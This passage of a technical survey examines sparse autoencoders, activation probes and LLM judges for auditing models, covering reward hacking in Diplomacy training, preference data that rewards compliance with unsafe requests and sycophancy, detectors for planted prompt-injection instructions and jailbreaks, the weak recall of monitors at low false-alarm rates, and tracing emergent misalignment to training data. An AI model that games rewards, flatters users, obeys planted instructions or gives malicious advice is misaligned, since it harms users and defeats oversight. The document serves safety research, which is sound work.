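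For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 generated hypotheses from Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries of the games. The researchers tested the hypotheses from each source in three ways. Three developers of the training environment rated whether each hypothesis was worth exploring. An LLM judge tried to identify which of two 250-token excerpts came from later in training, with and without the hypothesis as a hint. 32 volunteers did the same task.

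| Source of hypotheses | Developers' rating (0 to 1) | Significantly helped the LLM judge | Improved volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped SAE features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | not tested |
| LLM summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

The developers gave their highest ratings to the source that did worst in both later tests. However, the excerpts were a poor test of the summaries, because a hypothesis about alliances over a whole game is hard to apply to 250 tokens. The automated test also favored the SAE, because one excerpt in each pair was chosen from a place where the feature was active. The volunteers' results are probably closer to what a developer would experience, and 5 of the 12 grouped features did not help the volunteers. A hint about foreign languages lowered their accuracy by 28 points because several excerpts contained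 no foreign language. The volunteers gave 277 answers about 18 hypotheses, or roughly 15 each, so the result for any one hypothesis is uncertain.

The most useful finding concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. The model received a small reward for each message it sent, and one feature tracked a rise in duplicate messages. While investigating this by hand, the researchers noticed that the model had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Once they knew about the duplicates, a simple text-matching rule was enough to count them and confirm both trends.

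Features also gave an early sign that the second run was failing. A feature for the command that ends a phase of the game began to differ between the two runs at step 6, while their rewards stayed similar until step 9. Only the successful run learned to use the command properly. The researchers found this afterwards by comparing one successful run with one failing run, so it isn't clear how many false alarms the method would raise across many healthy runs.

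They also put ten of the grouped hypotheses into the instructions of an untrained model, which raised its average score from 38.2 to 43.7 (reported p = 0.006). Their averages and spreads give that p-value if each condition had 20 games, but they describe ten games, which would give about 0.05. The hypotheses may well describe good play, but this experiment is weaker evidence of that than a p-value of 0.006 would be.

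### What human feedback rewards

Preference data pose a similar problem. A developer can see which response people chose but usually not why. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, set out to recover the reasons without guessing them in advance. They adapted the SAE by training it on dense embeddings of whole responses instead of a reader model's activations for each token. For each pair of responses A and B, they subtract one embedding from the other, and the SAE rewrites this difference using about four of 32 features. Each feature describes a way in which the two responses can differ, such as one using emojis and the other not. They then fit

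P(people choose A) = s(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

where s is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The strength of feature j in the difference is zⱼ, and ℓ is the difference in word count. A positive βⱼ means that people tend to choose the response with more of that property when the lengths are equal. Without the length term, properties that merely go along with longer answers would look like preferences.

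The researchers applied this method to seven datasets. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusal had the largest effect of any property, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request, and people overwhelmingly chose the other, which often complied. In HH-RLHF, another widely used dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets, as is common, trains a model on conflicting preferences.

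Earlier work had found that training on Arena data makes models less safe. Movva and colleagues identified which examples were responsible. When they reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these examples, a model trained on the data to score responses was much safer.

Three checks support the features. First, a language model compared each label with 300 new pairs, and the researchers discarded labels that did not predict the feature's values. Second, three outside machine-learning researchers rated the 47 features that predicted people's choices in five of the datasets. They found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. Third, an LLM judge compared the features with written reasons that some annotators had given for their choices, which the SAE had never received. The judge matched 60.4% of the reasons to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly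 chosen inactive ones. The 33.3% match rate for inactive features suggests that many matches are loose.

Even a well-labelled feature can be misinterpreted. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. The result could be mistaken for hostility to the subject, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these choices might still learn to avoid sustainability even when it is relevant.

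### Predicting what preference training will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, went further by predicting how training would change a model, then training it to check the predictions. They used Dolci, the open post-training data behind Olmo 3, and an already fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model. Because single features are narrow, they first grouped features that tend to be active together.

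One version of their method looks for behaviour tied to a kind of prompt. For each example, a program subtracts the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one. It then computes

Δ(k, m) = (mean of uₘ over examples with prompts of type k) − (mean of uₘ over all other examples)

where uₘ is how much more strongly the features in group m are active in the chosen response. Suppose that praise for the user's ideas is 0.8 stronger in the chosen response on physics prompts, but only 0.1 stronger elsewhere. Then Δ is 0.7, and the developer has a specific hypothesis, namely that the data teach the model to praise people's ideas about physics. Subtracting the second mean matters because chosen responses may be longer in general, which makes many features more active.

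The other version starts from a property of responses and looks for the parts of the dataset where that property is rewarded. It groups examples by the combined concepts in both responses, then measures whether the preferred responses in each group tend to have the property or lack it. The researchers kept only effects that had the same direction in two separate halves of the data.

The researchers compared the model's responses before and after preference training. The second version's predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (R² = 0.9). For the prompt-specific version, the figure was 58%. Many of its prompt types make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. Both figures come from responses to Dolci's own prompts, so they don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on new kinds of prompt.

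The second version indicated that Dolci rewards compliance with unsafe requests. After training, the model did refuse fewer harmful requests, and so did three other models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement, so training on the data seems to have reduced refusals in general.

The prompt-specific version found stranger problems. It suggested that training on the data would make the model sycophantic about physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise which benchmark a question came from, and add links on sensitive topics. All four behaviours increased after training, and almost all of the links were invented. These were among the most striking hypotheses the researchers found, so this result is weak evidence of how often a typical hypothesis is right. The behaviours were harder to prevent than to find. The best intervention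 reduced each one on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links.

The physics case is the clearest example of a problem that a search for problems named in advance would probably have missed. The model scored high on general tests of sycophancy before preference training, and its scores changed only slightly afterwards. A developer who ran those tests would have had no reason to suspect that the model had learned anything new about flattery or physics from the preference data.

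### How well does the discovery argument hold up?

These cases support Peng and colleagues' claim that SAEs can suggest useful concepts nobody had named, though the evidence is not fully independent, since Rajiv Movva and Emma Pierson worked on both the position paper and the study of human feedback. The cases give less support to the idea that SAEs have no strong competitors at discovery. Language models can also propose hypotheses, and they matched the SAE when Jiang and colleagues compared only two datasets. In the Diplomacy study, LLM summaries and SAE features mostly found different things, with summaries better at capturing strategy over a whole game and features better at capturing small habits of wording. Jiang and colleagues' main LLM baseline was a cheap model from 2025, and a current model might miss less.

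The argument about errors also has a gap, because checking hypotheses afterwards can remove false ones but can't recover those the method missed. Suppose a fault occurs in 10% of a new model's responses and in none of the old model's, and the best feature for it is active on a fifth of the faulty responses. The difference between the datasets is then 2 percentage points, which is below Jiang and colleagues' threshold of 3, so the hypothesis would not appear. A fault in 1% of responses would fall below the threshold even with a perfect feature. Lowering the threshold would let in more noise, because with tens of thousands of features, some will differ by chance. Comparing whole datasets is therefore a good way to find a model's common behaviors. A rare fault is likely to appear only if the developer first narrows the data to the kind of prompt that triggers it, or if the fault consists of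 two features that seldom occur apart.

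## Does it find rare behaviour better than ordinary classifiers?

Once developers know about a rare fault, they usually want to find every other case of it in the logs. If ten of 10 million transcripts show the fault, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate (a tenth of the rate in the earlier example) still flags about 10,000 ordinary transcripts along with nine real cases. More generally, when a share p of the transcripts has the fault,

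precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. Here a reviewer would have to read about 1,100 flagged transcripts for each real case.

A second check can make the task manageable. If an LLM judge with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate reads only the flagged transcripts, about 8 real cases and 100 false ones remain. This assumes the two detectors make independent errors, which is optimistic. The ordinary transcripts that the first detector wrongly flags tend to be confusing ones, such as a lecture on malware, and the judge may wrongly flag them too. If it kept 20% of these false cases, 2,000 would remain.

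### What average scores hide

Most studies test detectors on datasets where a large share of the examples are positive. The table compares three hypothetical detectors on a balanced test of 500 bad and 500 ordinary texts and on the 10 million transcripts.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy on the balanced test | Real cases found in the logs | False flags in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
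| 90% | 1% | 94.5% | 9 | 100,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 95.0% | 9 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 0.01% | 90.0% | 8 | 1,000 |

On the balanced test, the first two detectors score almost the same and the third scores worst, even though the third is by far the most useful for searching the logs.

Many studies report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad text scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It has the same weakness as accuracy. If a detector ranks 1% of 10 million ordinary transcripts above all the bad ones and the rest below them, its AUROC is 0.99, but a reviewer going down the list would read 100,000 ordinary transcripts before reaching the first bad one.

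Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports on a probe that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but when Gao used separate data to set a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, the probe caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once.

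Each of Gao's cases contained ten attempts at the same task, and one alarm on a harmless attempt was enough to count as a false alarm. Such errors add up quickly. If a detector has n independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability f, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 5% and ten attempts, this is 40%. Similarly, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of turns would flag about 9.5% of harmless 100-turn transcripts. A false-positive rate therefore means little unless the researchers state whether it applies to tokens, turns or whole transcripts.

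Low rates also take a lot of data to verify. To be 95% confident that any threshold keeps the false-positive rate below f, a developer needs at least

m = log(0.05) / log(1 − f)

independent ordinary examples. That is 59 for a rate of 5%, about 3,000 for 0.1%, and about 3 million for one in a million. In another of Gao's tests, on an agent that used a web browser, there were only 23 such examples, too few to set a threshold even for 10%.

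### SAE features against probes on raw activations

When researchers have plenty of labelled examples, probes on raw activations usually do better than SAE features. Results from one such task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts, led Google DeepMind's team to lower the priority of SAE research in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, additions meant to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Other prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training data.

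A linear probe on the raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.999 on these new prompts. The best single SAE feature did much worse, and could not even separate the training examples properly. A probe on about 20 features separated them but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a detector with a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. It did almost as well as the ordinary probe on familiar prompts, but its score was 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new ones. The SAE had therefore lost information that the probe needed to classify the new prompts.

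The features were still useful for finding a flaw in the datasets. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test with 113 datasets, on subjects ranging from grammar to newspaper headlines. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of several detectors, first without SAE probes and then with them. Adding SAE probes made the final results slightly worse on average when training data were plentiful. It gave no meaningful average improvement when the researchers used as few as two training examples, reduced the share of positives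 to as little as 5%, or deliberately mislabelled some examples.

Part of the disagreement with earlier, more favourable studies comes from how the detectors combine tokens. When all the detectors used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. In a test on 60 datasets, their share of wins rose to 19.6% when they could use each feature's maximum over the whole text. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, with learned weights for the tokens. Much of the SAE probes' apparent advantage had come from seeing more of the text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the two first authors, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those they had published a few months earlier.

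A single feature can also be narrower than it looks. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not activate on the French phrase. Someone searching multilingual logs with this feature would miss cases without any sign of the problem.

Later work has been somewhat more favourable to SAEs. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) studied a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, detecting wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They compared an ordinary probe on the last token with a probe that used each SAE feature's maximum activation over the text. The SAE probe generally did better, except on film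 reviews, where most of the relevant information seemed to be in the last token.

They also tested a "prompted probe", which adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trains a probe on the activations at the end of the question. It needed the fewest labelled examples, and with plenty of examples it did about as well as the SAE probe. It also worked well when trained on English and tested on other languages, where the SAE probe did poorly. The disadvantage is that every new question requires additional computation on every text, although the text itself can be processed once and the result reused.

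These results don't show which method would be best for a rare fault. The harassment test had 149 positive and 373 negative examples, and the researchers reported only AUROC. They also mention informally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on more data, matched or slightly exceeded the best of these methods.

The clearest case in favour of SAE probes comes from a company that develops them. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes detectors for personal information in the conversations of a Japanese company's AI agents. The developers trained the detectors on synthetic examples and tested them on real data. SAE probes generalised to the real data much better than other probes did, and were about as accurate as LLM judges. Smith and colleagues found the reverse for harmful intent, so neither result reliably predicts how SAE probes will perform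 on a new task.

### Learning from a handful of examples

A developer investigating a new fault may have only two or three confirmed cases but millions of ordinary transcripts. Tyagi and Heimersheim measured how much extra negative examples help in detecting spam and dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, using all the available negatives instead of an equal number raised AUROC by about 0.05 for both tasks. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall rose by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 points for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC was below 0.01.

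The benefit of the extra negatives did not clearly carry over to a different kind of text. On spam text messages, they slightly raised the email detectors' AUROC but lowered recall by 3 points. What a detector learns from ordinary emails may not apply to ordinary text messages. The negatives should therefore come from the logs the developer plans to search.

A language model can also write more positive examples. Doubling the number of spam emails this way raised recall by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples would. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the average detector worse, probably because the generated emails resembled each other and the detectors began to learn their style, but SAE probes continued to improve. For a subtle fault, however, a developer may not be able to tell whether the generated examples are realistic.

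Half of the examples in these tests were positive. With a 1% false-positive rate, the detectors could only serve as a first filter when searching millions of transcripts.

With such small samples, a developer can look for SAE features that all the examples share, but some will be shared by chance. If an SAE had 65,536 features, each active in 10% of texts independently of the others, about 66 would be active in any three texts by chance. Feature labels can help someone decide which shared features are relevant. When Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to discard features whose labels looked irrelevant, detectors improved slightly on two of the three tasks they examined. The improvement was much smaller than the loss from moving to new data.

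### Probes against text classifiers and LLM judges

Probes are more efficient than ordinary classifiers because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites studies in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent earlier than text classifiers did. It is less clear whether probes are more accurate.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made an unusually fair comparison by training probes and text classifiers on the same 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The probes used activations from 15 open models. Nearly every detector was close to perfect on prompts similar to the training ones. The researchers then tested the detectors on 2,248 reworded requests, such as harmful requests with a persuasive justification and harmless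 ones with alarming words. The table shows the share of harmful requests each method caught when its false-positive rate matched that of the model's own refusals, typically about 4.5%.

| Method | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| Classifier on word frequencies | 23.9% |
| Linear probe on activations | 31.5% |
| Linear classifier on dense embeddings | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on dense embeddings | 34.9% |
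| Small neural network on activations | 36.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |

The activation probes beat the word-frequency classifier but did about as well as classifiers on dense embeddings. Their one consistent advantage was on harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the matching embedding classifier's, and higher in all 15 models. This suggests that activations help most when wording hides the purpose of a request.

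These probes used the activation at the end of the user's request. A detector that used the last token before the model's reply caught 44%, but the activations there mostly reflected whether the model was about to refuse. This makes them a poor basis for searching deployment logs, because the model is likely to have complied readily in the worst cases.

Gao found larger benefits from adding a probe to a text classifier on two other tasks. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the classifier alone caught 38% of high-stakes situations in user messages, and the combination caught 64%. For predicting whether a model would refuse a request, adding the probe raised the share caught from 61% to 72%. On the planted instructions, however, the text classifier and the main activation probe each caught only 2 of the 38 cases.

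These comparisons can only show that probes have a practical advantage. As Gao points out, a model's activations are fully determined by the text it processes and its fixed parameters. An ideal text classifier could therefore do at least as well as any probe. But a probe uses the results of the model's processing, which already includes much of the interpretation of the text, and a small classifier might need far more training data to learn to do the same.

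*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison with LLM judges, on detecting help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained a probe on the activations of Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. They divided long working sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and used about a million labelled chunks. The probe keeps a running memory of the session, so its score at each token also reflects what came before. They compared it with three general-purpose language models, which read each chunk with the preceding text and scored it against a written policy.

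With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test. Kimi K3, one of the LLM judges, caught 72.7%. But the probe had trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, in which a language model worked through many questions about each chunk, while the judges had only the policy and a single attempt. The probe's advantage could therefore come as much from its million specialised training examples as from its use of activations. Testing a text classifier trained on the same chunks would distinguish between these explanations, and Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that it might perform nearly as well as the probe.

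The judges did better on isolated requests when false positives had to be very rare. Alfano and colleagues tested 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests at the stricter of their two thresholds, which they had set to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions in the validation data.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 67.6% | 2.00% |
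| GLM-5.3 Flash | 62.2% | 0.27% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6% | 0.13% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.7% | 0.13% |

If these rates held for 10 million requests, ten of them harmful, the probe would find about seven of the ten and raise 200,000 false flags. Kimi K3 would find about six and raise 13,000 false flags, which is a much better starting point for a reviewer. The exact ratio is unreliable because Kimi K3's false-flag rate of 0.13% comes from a single request out of 750.

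*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) compared an activation probe with two text-based safety models on several kinds of jailbreak. At a 1% false-positive rate, all three missed many of the harmful responses, and the best detector varied with the kind of jailbreak.

### Why the results differ

Trained probes usually beat SAE features mainly because they learn from labelled examples. Training can point a probe in any direction in activation space, whereas an SAE probe can only combine directions the SAE has already learned. If the SAE has missed the relevant concept, more labels can't fully make up for it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the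 variance in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well without finding the right concepts.

Without labelled examples, the alternatives to SAE features are methods that need only a description, such as LLM judges and dense embeddings. Peng and colleagues argue that the case for features is stronger when nobody has described the fault either. Once a developer has used features to find and confirm a few examples, they can train a probe on those examples and use it for the rest of the search. The evidence for features is weakest when the developer already has a handful of examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this case and found that features had no advantage on average.

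Features can still be worth using when people need to understand why a detector flagged something. *GateWatch* (2026), which builds detectors from readable logical rules, found that the best activation probe was more accurate but had no rule a person could read. A reviewer who can see that a detector relies on question marks can fix it before it runs on millions of transcripts.

The best way to train a probe also depends on how much text it has to flag. Alfano and colleagues found that probes trained on labelled chunks were better at locating the harmful part of a session, while probes trained on one label per session were better at picking out harmful sessions. A developer who wants to search logs for whole transcripts may therefore need a different detector from one who wants to interrupt a model at the right moment.

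### No test at realistic rarity

None of these studies tested detectors on faults as rare as one in a thousand transcripts. Harmful sessions made up 45% of Alfano and colleagues' main test data, and harassment made up 29% of Tillman and Mossing's. The lowest share of positives in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests was 5%. The results show how well detectors separate good examples from bad ones, but not how many real cases a reviewer would find near the top of a ranking of millions of ordinary transcripts.

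The closest evidence comes from 3,217 harmless coding sessions that Alfano and colleagues used to measure false alarms. At the stricter threshold, their probe flagged three sessions and the LLM judges flagged none. With so few sessions, the judges' true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.12%, or 12,000 false flags in 10 million sessions. That is more than the detector at the start of this comparison would produce.

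In a realistic test, researchers would hide a few known cases among several million ordinary transcripts and count how many appear in the first thousand results. They would also have to read the other results near the top, because some of the supposedly ordinary transcripts might contain real cases that nobody had found.

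## How are activations used to trace a behaviour to training examples?

The training examples that cause a bad behaviour may look nothing like it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. A developer who searched the training data for robbery would probably have found nothing relevant.

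Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. The direct method is to retrain the model without one example and see what changes, but testing a million examples this way would take a million training runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effect from gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's weights, or from activations, which take much less computation.

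### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the result of retraining without doing any. Suppose that training has found the weights θ̂ that give the lowest average loss over the dataset. The loss L(z) measures how badly the model predicts the response in example z. If z counts for slightly more in the average, by an amount ε, the best weights shift:

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how much the loss on z rises as each weight increases. The Hessian, H, is a matrix describing how sharply the average loss over the dataset curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, moving the weights far would greatly increase the loss on the other examples, so z can move them only a little. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H accounts for this.

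Let φ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular malicious response. The influence of z on φ is then

I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that giving z more weight strengthens the behaviour. Removing z from a dataset of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n.

The formula assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, which is not true of language models. It also takes a lot of computation. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it with methods such as EK-FAC, which uses much smaller matrices for each layer. Even so, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the calculation as intractable for a model as large as the one in that project. The model's developers instead retrieve the training passages whose internal representations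 are most similar to an output's, without estimating the effect of removing those passages.

Methods that compare gradients can also give too much weight to the form of a text. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true-or-false, multiple choice and JSON. Gradients for questions from different benchmarks with the same type of answer had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise. When the questions came from the same benchmark but had different types of answer, the similarity was about zero. The test measured gradient similarity without a Hessian, so it does not show how much form would affect a full influence function.

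*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) reports a similar problem with influence functions. A fine-tuned model had answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. The researchers grouped the training examples by SAE feature and calculated which groups had most influenced this answer. The top groups were about legal terms, tax relief and food, which had little to do with the malice the researchers wanted to explain.

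### From influence functions to a simple projection

Kowal and colleagues' solution is to trace the strength of a concept instead of the probability of one response. Let v be a direction for the concept, such as a probe or an SAE feature, and let a(x) be the model's activation on text x at a chosen layer. The strength of the concept is v·a(x), the dot product of the two vectors. The influence of a training example on it is

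I_v(z) = −∇(v·a(x_test))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

(The paper omits the minus sign, which is required for a positive score to mean that the example strengthens the concept.) On the revenge question, this method ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest, and most of their influence came from the malicious half of the training data.

This method, which the researchers call Concept Influence, still needs the Hessian and a gradient for every training example. Through a series of approximations, they derive two scores from it that need much less computation.

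Replacing the Hessian H with the identity matrix removes it from the formula. The score then no longer accounts for how much each weight change would raise the loss on the rest of the dataset. Suppose a model has two weights, the concept's gradient is (1, 1), and H is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5. Example A has a loss gradient of (−2, 0) and example B has one of (0, −1). With the Hessian, A scores 2/4 = 0.5 and B scores 1/0.5 = 2. Without it, A scores 2 and B scores 1, so the order reverses.

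**Dropping the Jacobians.** A Jacobian, J, is a matrix that records how each entry of an activation changes with each weight. The chain rule allows the remaining formula to be written in terms of activations:

I_v(z) ≈ −vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ ∇ₐL(z)

Here ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation instead of the weights. The product of the two Jacobians describes how a weight update made on the training text would change activations on the test text. Replacing this product with the identity matrix gives

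I_v(z) ≈ −v·∇ₐL(z)

The formula no longer includes the test text, so the score assumes that training changes activations in the same way on every text. This assumption is risky for emergent misalignment, where the puzzle is why training on one subject affects behaviour on others.

**Replacing the gradient with a difference.** The vector −∇ₐL(z) points in the direction that would make the training response more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by subtracting the activation on the model's own response, y′, from the activation on the training response, y, to the same prompt x:

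projection difference = v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

This step is closer to an analogy than a derivation, because the gradient depends on how the later layers use the activation and the difference does not. Chen and colleagues had already proposed the resulting formula in their 2025 paper on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as malice or sycophancy.

**Dropping the model's own response.** The simplest score keeps only the first term:

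vector filter = v·a(x, y)

This method measures how strongly the training response expresses the concept, so it is an ordinary search with a probe or a feature. It does not account for whether the model would have responded the same way before training.

### When the two scores disagree

An example with invented numbers shows why the model's own response matters. Suppose activations have only two entries, and the direction for malice is v = (0.6, 0.8). One training example pairs a request for a villain's speech in a play with a suitably menacing response. The other pairs a question about insulin with advice to skip doses.

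| Quantity | Villain's speech | Insulin advice |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the training response | (5, 5) | (2, 3) |
| Activation on the model's own response | (4.5, 5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Vector filter | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Projection of the model's own response | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| Projection difference | 0.3 | 3.2 |

The vector filter ranks the villain's speech first because it is more menacing. But the model already writes menacing villains, so training on the speech would change it little. Projection difference ranks the insulin advice first because the model's own answer was much safer.

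The disadvantage of projection difference is that the model has to write a response to every prompt in the dataset. Each response is usually one of many it could have written, so the score depends partly on chance. If the model happened to write an unusually mild villain, the speech in the dataset would score higher.

### How well the approximations work

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning datasets, each half benign and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions with made-up evidence, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and faulty answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each mixture, ranked the examples with each method, and then retrained the models on different parts of the ranking. An LLM judge scored the resulting models for malice and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

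For malice in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The methods that need less compute also beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and medical advice datasets, where the bad examples resembled the test questions. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference did best on those two datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, with a score of about 5, so subtracting what the model would have written anyway helped.

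The low-compute methods did much worse on the faulty maths. The vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, and projection difference became less reliable than the gradient methods. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the faulty answer multiplies 48 by 2 instead of dividing. Nothing in that text is malicious, so there is little reason to expect its activations to point towards malice. A gradient can still reflect how training on such an answer would change the model's weights. The low-compute methods are therefore weakest where a developer most needs attribution, because an ordinary search for malicious text would also miss these examples.

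In several cases, training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples produced a more malicious model than training on the full mixture. On insecure code, the malice score rose from about 1 to about 10.

The researchers also timed each method on 1,000 of the opinion examples:

| Method | Time | What it needs for each example |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | One reading of the training response |
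| Projection difference | 142 seconds | The same, plus a response written by the model |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | A gradient |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | A gradient |

The vector filter was about 20 times faster than the gradient methods, not counting the time those methods need to compute the inverse Hessian. Including that time would make the difference larger, although a developer can compute the Hessian approximation once and reuse it for other behaviours.

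The most practical test used OpenAssistant, a public collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers. About 2 to 3% of its content is toxic. The researchers wanted to teach an untuned Qwen2-7B model to follow instructions without making it malicious, so they ranked the English conversations and trained the model on those that seemed safest.

| Training data | Instruction-following score | Malice score |
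|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0.5 |
| All conversations | 67 | 2.3 |
| Safest 5% according to the vector filter | 67 | 0.8 |

The vector filter did better here than methods that take more compute. But training on the full dataset raised malice by less than 2 points out of 100, so there was little harm to prevent. Some of the improvement may come from using less data, since malice generally rose with the amount of training. Comparing the result with several random 5% samples would separate the effect of the selection from that of the smaller dataset.

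In a summary of their work, Kowal and colleagues recommend gradient methods when the training data differ greatly from the situations in which the behaviour appears, and methods that use less compute when the two are similar. The lower-compute methods also require only the original model, so a developer can use them to screen a dataset before training on it. The gradient methods in these experiments started from a model that had already learned the behaviour.

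### Persona vectors

All these scores depend on a good direction v. To find a persona vector, a researcher contrasts activations, as with the contrastive pairs used for search. The researcher prompts a model to show a trait in one set of responses and avoid it in another, then subtracts the average activation of the second set from that of the first.

The two sets of responses usually differ in wording as well as character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids this by using the same responses in both sets. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first writes each response under a neutral instruction. It then reads the response twice, once after an instruction that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as careful. Any difference in the response's activations therefore comes from the description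 of the speaker.

Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including code and sports, and kept four directions for each. The directions for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. They were mostly distinct from directions for writing style.

These persona directions came from the model before any harmful fine-tuning. When Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout training on bad data, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. When Nadaf added the persona directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

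This supports using the original model to screen data, because a direction found before training can affect what the model learns. However, all the results come from one model, and removing the directions also prevented it from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The results do not show that projecting individual examples onto the directions would find the most harmful ones.

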